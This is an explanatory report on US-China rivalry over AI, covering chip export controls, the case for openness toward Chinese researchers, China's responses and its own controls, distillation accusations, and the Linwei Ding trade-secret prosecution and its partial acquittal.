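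The senators were unmoved. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that any route by which advanced chips reached China had to be "slammed shut", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting profit before security. McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration seems less keen to go further, since Bessent thinks the present controls suffice. ABC News' *Nvidia faces challenges despite Huang's return* (2026) quotes Shaoyu Yuan of New York University, who expects the political damage to take the form of longer licence reviews. This opposition doesn't make Huang's economic reasoning wrong, but few allies in Congress are now willing to repeat it.

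### The case for openness and fair treatment

The second case comes from advocacy groups and university scientists rather than chip sellers. The Asian American Scholar Forum speaks for academics. The APA Justice network formed in 2015, the year prosecutors dropped charges against the Chinese-born scientists Sherry Chen, a hydrologist, and Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has represented Xi in court, and many university scientists have signed open letters. They have interests too, since American universities rely on foreign students for fees and laboratory work.

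They argue first that the United States did not produce its lead alone. Mahmood warned that 38% of top AI researchers in the United States earned their first degree in China, but that figure also shows how much talent the country would lose if they left. Six of the eight researchers who wrote the 2017 Google paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, were born outside the United States. Transformers also rely on residual connections, a way of training very deep networks that four researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory made practical and published in 2015.

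Scientists made a version of this argument during the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, considered whether to restrict university research that the Soviet Union was reading. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, meaning that a country stays ahead by discovering things faster. Ronald Reagan largely adopted the advice in 1985, in a directive that keeps fundamental research open unless the government classifies it.

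Supporters of restriction can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike universities, do not publish their most valuable methods, so a principle about published physics is little help in deciding how to guard those methods. This is a good answer to the argument about published papers, but it does not address the argument about people. Both companies recruit from universities, and a student who never comes to Stanford is less likely to join either one.

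### What suspicion costs

In February 2018 the FBI director, Christopher Wray, told senators that China posed a "whole-of-society threat" and mentioned professors, scientists and students as collectors of information. Asian American groups objected that this cast suspicion on a whole population. Their case does not depend on many wrongful convictions, because a researcher who sees a colleague lose a job and savings to an investigation that comes to nothing may avoid federal grants or take a job in Beijing or Toronto.

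A common error about probability makes the suspicion seem better founded than it is. The Justice Department has said that about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions allege conduct that would benefit China. That is a fact about defendants, and it says little about how likely a given Chinese researcher is to steal. By Bayes' rule,

P(thief | from China) = P(from China | thief) × P(thief) / P(from China)

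If one researcher in a thousand stole secrets (a rate chosen only for illustration), about 0.2% of Chinese researchers, or roughly one in 475, would be thieves. This calculation, 0.8 × 0.001 / 0.38, uses the 80% as the share of thieves who come from China, which favors the case for restrictions, and Mahmood's 38% as the Chinese share of all researchers. If scrutiny stopped every thief but drove away 1% of the other Chinese researchers, the United States would lose about five honest researchers for each thief it stopped.

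Whether five for one is a bad trade depends on what the thief would have taken. Supporters of restriction argue that one employee can copy in an evening what thousands of people spent years building. That is plausible for a frontier laboratory's training code. It is much less plausible for a university chemist who left a Chinese grant off a form, the kind of omission at issue in many of the academic cases. The comparison also assumes that scrutiny must be based on nationality, but a laboratory could catch some of the same thieves by logging everyone's downloads.

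Advocates of openness often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials accused him of communist sympathies in 1950, took away his security clearance and kept him under restriction for five years. He then went to China and led its missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former navy secretary, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". But a single case from the 1950s does not show how many AI researchers leave today, or why.

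### Punishing a person for a state

The fairness argument would hold even if nobody left. Criminal investigators normally start with an act and ask who did it, but the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018, started with a country. Margaret Lewis, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argued in her article *Criminalizing China* that grouping cases under that name attached suspicion to any connection with China. It also gave prosecutors a strategic reason to bring cases they might otherwise have dropped. Because prosecutors can't reach suspects in China, a penalty meant as a message to Beijing usually falls on someone who chose to live in America.

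The prosecution of Xiaoxing Xi, an ACLU client, shows how such cases can go wrong. In May 2015, armed FBI agents arrested Xi, a professor at Temple University in Philadelphia, on charges that he had shared the design of a restricted device with Chinese colleagues. Prosecutors dropped the case that September, after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device.

Supporters of prosecution have three answers. The first is that every prosecutor sets priorities, and nobody thinks a unit devoted to the Mafia puts all Italians on trial. The second is that China's talent programmes recruit people of Chinese descent, so even a fair prosecutor would charge a disproportionate number of them. The third is that courts exist to clear the innocent. The second answer is the strongest, and it means that the ethnic make-up of a list of defendants cannot prove bias. Proving it would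 require comparing the strength of the evidence against Chinese and other defendants. The third does little to help someone like Xi, who was arrested at gunpoint before the government had looked properly at the drawings.

Most of these critics do not oppose punishing theft. In September 2021, 177 Stanford professors asked the attorney general to end the China Initiative, while acknowledging that espionage backed by the Chinese government was a real problem. Prosecutors do not need a programme named after a country to charge an engineer with stealing files. The Justice Department dropped the name in 2022, but the House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to revive the programme under a different name.

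### Where the two cases conflict

Someone who cares only about openness and fairness can support very strict chip controls, because banning the sale of Blackwell chips to Beijing doesn't involve accusing any researcher. A ban may even reduce the temptation to protect the US lead by monitoring people. Hendrycks and his co-authors hold roughly this combination of views. Among export controls, the exception is the rule on disclosing controlled technology to foreign colleagues, which treats people differently based on their citizenship.

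Someone who cares only about sales can support harsh prosecutions, since a company that wants Chinese customers also wants to keep its secrets from them. American policy came close to this mixture for a few weeks in 2025, when Washington moved towards selling China more chips while admitting fewer of its students. On 28 May, the day Huang told investors that the Chinese market was "effectively closed to US industry", Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Trump soon said that Chinese students were welcome after all, and in July his administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip.

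The two groups also measure gains differently. When a researcher moves from Stanford to Beijing, advocates of openness see a loss, while Nvidia may see another developer who could write software for CUDA.

### What each case needs to be true

| Case | Factual claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Chinese companies would buy American chips in bulk if both governments let them | Weak orders even without Chinese restrictions |
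| Commercial | Buying from Nvidia keeps laboratories off Huawei's chips | Laboratories with plenty of Nvidia chips moving their code to Ascend anyway |
| Commercial | A lack of customers limits Huawei more than a lack of factory capacity | Huawei selling every chip it can make |
| Commercial | Lost Chinese sales reduce American research | Research budgets that keep growing without those sales |
| Openness | Enforcement is a main reason why researchers leave or stay away | Departures that track pay, family or Chinese job offers instead |
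| Openness | Those who leave matter to frontier AI | Departures mostly from other fields |
| Fair treatment | Prosecutors bring weaker cases against people of Chinese origin | Similar rates of dismissal and acquittal for comparable charges |

Smuggling complicates the second claim. If about a million restricted Nvidia chips reached China, as Nanos and colleagues estimate, many Chinese laboratories never had to stop using CUDA. Huawei's market would then have been less protected than Huang feared, though the controls would also have denied China less compute than their supporters hoped.

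## China's position and its own controls

Americans who debate these measures mostly agree that the United States should stay ahead but disagree about how. The Chinese government objects to the goal itself. It regards the measures as containment of a rising competitor and says Washington merely calls them security policy. It also accuses the United States of a double standard, although China restricts the movement of its own technology, companies and researchers.

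### The government's case

China accused the United States of overstretching national security before the two countries began arguing over copied models. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. A Chinese spokesperson called this another case of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025). The Foreign Ministry made the same complaint about the remote-access rule of November 2026. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun also called that rule "long-arm jurisdiction" because it governs what companies in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil may buy.

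American officials have supplied some of the evidence for the charge of containment. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". These remarks show that Washington wants a lead, but not that security is a pretext, since anyone who expects the best AI to decide wars, as Amodei does, will see keeping a lead as part of national security.

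China's Ministry of Commerce first responded to accusations of distillation in July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, a spokesperson called the threat "AI hegemonism" and pointed out that Chinese models come out very soon after the best American ones or at nearly the same time. This defence is limited, because a Chinese model released in the same week as an American one cannot have learned from it but may have learned from the American model's predecessor. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry flatly denied distillation by Chinese companies while arguing that companies in both countries do it widely.

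China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply on 9 September, a day after three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) says the accusation has no basis in fact or law. It describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and says American companies' own research reports disclose that they have used it on Chinese models. The ministry also accuses some American companies of abusing their market position by imposing unfair user terms, such as broad geographic restrictions. This is its most interesting legal argument, because Chinese companies could admit breaking the terms and still claim that the terms were illegitimate.

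The spokesperson offered talks but threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of cracking down on distillation". The American agencies had written that the activity took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press (2026), and the ministry did not respond to that point. Chen and Li object that the agencies published no evidence, but the ministry also published none for its denial.

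### Fudan's argument and the companies' replies

In May, the AI governance centre at Fudan University, a leading state university in Shanghai, made a more careful case in *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The paper begins with the history of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015 as a way for a small model to learn from a large one. Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained their Alpaca and Vicuna models on text from OpenAI's models. The Fudan scholars ask why the same practice becomes theft when Chinese companies adopt it.

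Stanford trained Alpaca for research on about 52,000 examples. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting far more, over 16 million exchanges, through fraudulent accounts to build commercial products.

The Fudan scholars' second argument is that distillation cannot explain China's progress, because a model's answers do not reveal how its developer designed the network or made it efficient to run. Chinese laboratories did original work on both. For example, DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts. The Fudan scholars also credit DeepSeek with mixture-of-experts designs, but Google researchers were already applying these to language models in 2017. A laboratory can also invent an efficient network and still train it on Claude's answers. The Fudan scholars themselves predict that American measures against distillation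 could cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data and raise the cost of the last stages of training, which suggests that American outputs are important to Chinese developers.

They say American motives are financial. If training a frontier model costs billions of dollars and a competitor can reproduce much of the result cheaply, the investment earns less, so companies ask the government to protect it. This is plausible, since American companies do have that interest, but it doesn't settle whether the competitor broke the rules.

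Among the accused companies, DeepSeek has given the most specific public answer, but only about an older model, R1. DeepSeek told reviewers of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that it had not trained the model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and so might have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek's answer does not cover Claude or the models DeepSeek released in 2026.

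On 23 September the technology site Gizmodo reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Doing so would have given the companies Claude's answers to train on. The inquiry does not prove that either company forwarded queries or trained on the answers, but it is in tension with the Commerce Ministry's assurance two weeks earlier that the American charge was unfounded.

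### Self-reliance

China's practical response to the American measures is to try to depend less on the United States. In 2024 the government raised a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, more than twice the size of the first fund ten years earlier. In early 2025 it added a fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, for AI companies. The AI fund is modest next to the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in one financial year. State money probably matters more for chip factories than for AI laboratories, several of which have rich private backers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot. Z.ai is closer to the state and took money from several city governments in 2025.

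Chinese chipmakers need customers as well as factories, so the government has created demand for their chips. In November 2025 Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30% complete.

Chinese developers win users abroad by giving away their models' weights. Once a company in Jakarta or San Francisco has downloaded a copy, no government can cut it off from that copy. The Fudan scholars count more than 113,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen, against 27,000 from Meta's Llama. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. By early September 2026, its customers had used Chinese models more than American ones for 19 weeks running. These figures are good evidence about developers who shop around, many of whom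 care about price, but they leave out most of the people who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Chinese companies may stop releasing the weights of their best models. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models and raising the penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (July 2026). Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so any new limits had not ended such releases by then.

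### Recruiting abroad

China also pays scientists to move there or return. The Thousand Talents Plan, which the Communist Party launched in 2008, offered salaries, laboratories and housing to researchers working overseas. Beijing stopped publicising the plan after American investigations made its name a liability. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was recruiting chip specialists and others with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, roughly $420,000 to $700,000. Since October 2025, a new K visa has let young foreign science and technology graduates enter without a job offer.

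Chinese institutions can legitimately offer a researcher more money, a better laboratory or a chance to live near ageing parents. American companies recruit in the same way, often with larger sums, and most people who accept a Chinese offer break no law. But some Thousand Talents contracts were improper because they gave the Chinese institution rights to work done with American grants, or told the recruit to keep the arrangement secret. A researcher who hides a second post from an employer or a federal funding agency deceives them even without passing on any secrets. A 2022 law bars people in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. The terms it treats as malign include unauthorised transfers of intellectual property and promises not to disclose participation.

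Programmes can also reward theft even if they do not require it, because an applicant with valuable technology has a better chance of being accepted. Xiaorong You, a chemist who had worked for Coca-Cola, took secret formulas for drink-can linings and used them in an application to Thousand Talents, with a Chinese company as partner. A jury convicted her of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in 2021. Her case does not show how common such theft was among other recruits.

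### The controls China uses

| Control | Introduced | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for seven rare earths and magnets made with them | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider rare-earth rules reaching foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences or bans for the export of listed technologies | 2001; AI-related entries from 2020 | In force |
| Travel approval for leading private-sector AI staff | Early 2026; some families by September | In use, according to press reports |
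| Exit bans for breaches of technology-export rules | 15 September 2026 | In force |
| Security review of foreign investment | January 2021 | In force; Manus sale reversed in 2026 |
| Pressure on companies not to buy American AI chips | Mid-2025 | Continued in 2026 |
| Crime of supplying trade secrets to foreigners | March 2021 | In force |
| Broader definition of espionage | July 2023 | In force |

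Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and some chipmaking equipment, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Under the October 2025 rules, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. China would have reviewed applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with military uses. China suspended these rules a month later and has since extended the waivers, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The narrower April rules still apply, and rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

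The travel limits are harder to document because officials notify people privately. Bloomberg reported on 28 September that some executives at AI and chip companies now need approval for even short foreign trips by their spouses and children. Leading staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek had come under restrictions earlier in the year. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a summary on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, adds that the approval requirement is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether all the families concerned face the same rule. The exit regulation of 15 September, by contrast, is public. It allows officials to stop citizens from leaving the country if they breach export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious researchers may respond by leaving early in their careers, before anyone puts them on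 a list.

China's best-known use of investment review was against the sale of Manus, an AI agent whose developer had already left the country. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. That spring it raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, which also took it outside American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the sale (China Money Network, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*, 2026). Meta maintained that the purchase had been lawful, but by June it had cut its data and operating ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter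 global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). The founders had resumed control by September, but the company's future ownership was still unsettled.

Beijing began applying pressure over chips in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. These limits helped keep H200 sales very low in 2026.

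China's trade-secret law is in one respect broader than the American crime of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state. Since 2021, China has had a separate crime of stealing trade secrets for, or illegally supplying them to, any foreign organisation or person, which would include a private company. The revised Counter-Espionage Law also covers documents and data "related to national security and interests", a phrase broad enough to worry foreign consultants doing routine market research.

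### How far the double-standard charge holds

The ministry is right that American companies train on Chinese outputs. Nvidia disclosed in 2025 that it had trained its Llama Nemotron models partly on reasoning it generated with DeepSeek R1. But DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. If the accusations against the Chinese laboratories are true, they lacked the permission that Nvidia had. The Fudan scholars' favourite example, the American coding company Cursor, has the same weakness. Cursor promoted its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot had published the weights for others to build on.

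The charge is stronger when applied to how American companies got their own data, since they trained on millions of books and web pages without asking the authors. It also holds for rules that reach into third countries. When China announced its October 2025 rules, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called them a "global supply-chain power grab", though American chip controls had worked in much the same way for years. Beijing condemns long-arm jurisdiction, yet it wrote those rules and then reversed the sale of a Singapore company to an American one.

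Beijing also cannot easily complain that American companies shut out Chinese customers, because China blocks ChatGPT and has required developers of public AI services to submit to official review since 2023. The two governments behave alike on takeovers. In 2017, Trump blocked a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, on national security grounds.

China's record on technology transfer makes its denials less persuasive. For decades, foreign companies, including carmakers, could enter parts of the Chinese market only through joint ventures with local companies, which often learned their partners' technology. Beijing denied forcing anyone to hand over technology, and many foreign companies accepted the terms because they wanted access to the market. Yet in a 2019 survey by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, 20% of members said they had felt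 compelled to transfer technology, double the share two years earlier. That year, after the United States and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization, China removed several of the disputed licensing rules and passed a law forbidding officials to force transfers. China's record on its 2015 promise not to hack companies for commercial gain is worse. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said in 2018 that China was well outside the agreement.

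This history is a reason not to rely on the ministry's account of what Chinese laboratories did, but it is poor evidence against any particular laboratory. The earlier pressure on foreign companies worked because they wanted access to China's market, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models there. DeepSeek's engineers also had no part in the car industry's joint ventures.

### What the truce and the summits settled

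Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended its newest rare-earth rules for a year, and the United States suspended its restrictions on subsidiaries of companies on its export restriction lists for the same period. Each side had found a control that hurt the other. The older US chip controls and China's April licensing rules stayed in place.

The two leaders met three more times by the end of November 2026. In Beijing in May, they adopted a framework for "strategic stability". By early September, they had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the Washington summit later that month established the dialogue, which is to cover AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The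 governments scheduled the next exchange for November. They also extended the truce by two months but postponed the argument over technology restrictions.

The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's official summary of the meeting mentioned neither chip controls nor rare earths. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Reuters that China had nonetheless gained from "the easing of the technology embargo". Washington eased the embargo by licensing the H200, but China bought few of those chips, and the November rule tightened access again. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said Beijing had learned to deliver on its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington takes a harder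 line. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and analysts expect Trump and Xi to discuss an extension at the Group of 20 meeting in Miami in December.

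## What prosecutors must prove, and the Linwei Ding case

In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). No American court will rule on so broad a claim, since a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person took particular information for a particular purpose. The Justice Department's most prominent AI case of this kind was against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who copied files from Google while looking for work, and later investors, in China.

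### Theft and espionage

Both federal crimes require a trade secret that its owner took reasonable steps to protect. They differ mainly in whom the defendant meant to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | A trade secret |
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, sending, receiving or possessing it without permission, or attempting or conspiring to do so | The same |
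| Benefit | Intent to benefit anyone except the owner economically | Intent or knowledge that the crime will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, economically or otherwise |
| Harm to the owner | Intended or known | Not required |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

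An engineer who copies files for a start-up usually meets the theft law's requirements of economic benefit and harm to the owner. So whether prosecutors can also win on espionage normally depends on the foreign-benefit element.

An instrumentality is any organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates. The term can cover a state-owned company or a public university, but it does not cover a private start-up merely because it is in Beijing. The defendant must also have the required intent or knowledge when committing the act. If an engineer copies files to get a better job and decides a year later to sell them to a foreign government, the copying was theft but not espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors would need another criminal act, such as sending the files abroad, that the engineer committed after forming the new plan.

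### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its data centres use graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. They cover Google's own AI chips (tensor processing units), the machines that house both kinds of chip, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the categories consists of a model's parameters. But a laboratory that keeps its chips busier gets more computing done on the same hardware, which is what Chinese developers short of chips need.

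Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. According to the indictment, this method helped Ding avoid immediate detection.

Reports of the case give very different page counts because they count different things. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in total, between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The relevant pages numbered 2,425, according to a detailed account of the trial in The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy. These are the "more than two thousand pages" mentioned in the government's announcement of the verdict.

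To convict Ding, prosecutors had to show that the information had some value because it was secret, but they did not have to put a price on it. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia. Ding's lawyers disputed that the information was secret. They argued that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently, according to *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (Poritz, 2026). The indictment, by contrast, says Google gave access to the secrets only to employees whose work required them, and lists badge checks, two-factor logins and a system that logged file transfers.

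Prosecutors relied on those logs to convict Ding, but Google had been slow to use them. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator questioned Ding by video, had Ding sign a statement that no copies remained, and closed the matter. Google found the earlier uploads only after it learned on 29 December that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, a day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

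### The start-ups and the talent programme

The timing of Ding's dealings in China became the central issue in the espionage case.

| Period | Copying | Dealings in China |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2022 | Uploads nearly 600 documents, 55 of which allegedly contain trade secrets | Rongshu, a private start-up in Beijing, offers Ding the post of chief technology officer |
| August 2022 to April 2023 | Uploads the rest of the 1,255 documents | Helps Rongshu look for money from private investors |
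| May to August 2023 | Uploads a product video that, prosecutors said, showed Google's technology | Founds Zhisuan and applies to MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator |
| September to November 2023 | Prosecutors charged no new copying | Talks to a state-owned company and local officials; presents Zhisuan to investors |
| December 2023 | Uploads 66 more files and downloads the earlier ones to a personal computer | Applies to a talent programme in Shanghai |

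Ding seems to have understood what the law protects. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him on the messaging service WeChat whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding, who had already copied hundreds of the documents, replied that they were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. The law draws roughly the same distinction between an employer's secrets and an employee's skill.

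Zhisuan planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. Ding told investors that the company only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to conditions in China. MiraclePlus took 7% of Zhisuan in return for seed money. According to prosecutors, Ding also deceived MiraclePlus by setting up a false email account in a Google vice president's name and using it to answer a reference request.

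State bodies appear late in the chronology. In November 2023, Ding reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, might invest 10 million yuan. Zhisuan also courted a government technology zone in Chongqing and signed an agreement with a university institute. In his December application to the talent programme, Ding said the product would help China reach computing power "on par with the international level".

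### From the indictments to the verdict

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced that indictment with a fourteen-count version that charged one count of theft and one of espionage for each of the seven categories.

Ding's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that § 1831 applies only if a foreign government is involved in the theft and the defendant discloses the secrets. Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in San Francisco, rejected both arguments. According to Courthouse News, a legal news service, he reasoned that the text requires no contact with the foreign government, even though the title includes the word "espionage." He also reasoned that it requires no disclosure, because a person can steal a secret intending to benefit a government and be caught before handing anything over.

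The ruling gave prosecutors a broad law to work with, but Judge Chhabria had doubts about the case from the start. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The theft charges do not support that suspicion, because the same US attorney's office had prosecuted another Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, who took files on self-driving cars and left for a company that Uber bought. The judge's suspicion is more plausible for the espionage charges.

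At the trial in January 2026, the defence portrayed Ding as a typical Silicon Valley employee who planned a company before leaving his job. "You can be a bad employee. That is not a crime," Lora Krsulich, one of his lawyers, told the jury. Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding sent the documents to anyone or opened them after the upload, but they pointed out that the copying and the business plans progressed together. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts on 29 January. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

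### Why the espionage verdict fell

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Chhabria to set the verdict aside. A judge may do this only if no rational juror could have found the crime proved beyond a reasonable doubt. On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

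The main reason was timing. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed theft by uploading files between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about state bodies came from the following autumn. At a hearing in May, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from contacts with state bodies in November that Ding had wanted to benefit them in the spring, Courthouse News reported.

Prosecutors first replied that later conduct can reveal an earlier plan. Ding later sought a partnership with state bodies, and prosecutor Casey Boome argued that Ding could have conceived it as far back as May 2022. Juries do draw such inferences, but in May 2022 Ding was talking to a recruiter and to private companies about jobs, which was a simpler explanation for the copying.

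In their second reply, prosecutors pointed to the download of December 2023, when Ding was already courting state customers, and called it part of one continuing crime. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the judge's answer that the theft was complete in April and that prosecutors never told the jury the December download was itself a theft. Grant Fondo, for the defence, said they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences". If he is right, the government lost the point partly because of how it presented the case, and a prosecutor with similar facts could charge the later download separately.

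Better presentation might not have been enough, because Chhabria also found the evidence from autumn 2023 itself weak. It suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). None of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to have ties to the government, and nothing showed that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials.

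This part of the reasoning is easier to attack. A supplier who expects to make money from a customer normally expects the customer to get something in return, and § 1831 requires only that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. A state-owned company that bought a supercomputer built with Google's methods would benefit even if Ding cared only about profit. To restore the verdict, though, prosecutors must also overcome the timing problem. They are appealing, which they can do because an appeals court could reinstate the jury's verdict without a second trial. Ding is appealing the theft convictions.

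Prosecutors have faced the same difficulty in other cases. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, noted in February that espionage charges are often less successful than similar charges because prosecutors struggle to prove an intent to benefit Beijing. It thought the Ding verdict might be a turning point, but the verdict lasted less than seven months.

### The sentence and how it compares

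On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000. Miller (2026) reports a fine of $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. That one day may matter more than the fine because Ding is a Chinese citizen. If the sentence is a year or more, immigration law can treat a theft as an aggravated felony, which usually leads to deportation.

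The seven theft counts alone carried a theoretical maximum of seventy years. Actual sentences depend much more on the federal sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow. In simplified form,

offence level = 6 + levels for the loss + other adjustments

Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the recommended sentence for a first offender is zero to six months at level 6 and about sixteen to twenty years at level 36. The loss can add up to 30 levels. A court may measure the loss from a stolen trade secret by its development cost or by how much value the secret lost through the theft, and the two amounts can differ enormously. Google still had its files, and no competitor is known to have used them, but the systems they described must have cost a great deal to develop.

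The defence argued that Ding belonged in the lowest sentencing range, zero to six months, because Google had lost nothing and he had not intended to cause a loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. Judge Chhabria's sentence was above that range but far below what a calculation based on Google's development costs would suggest.

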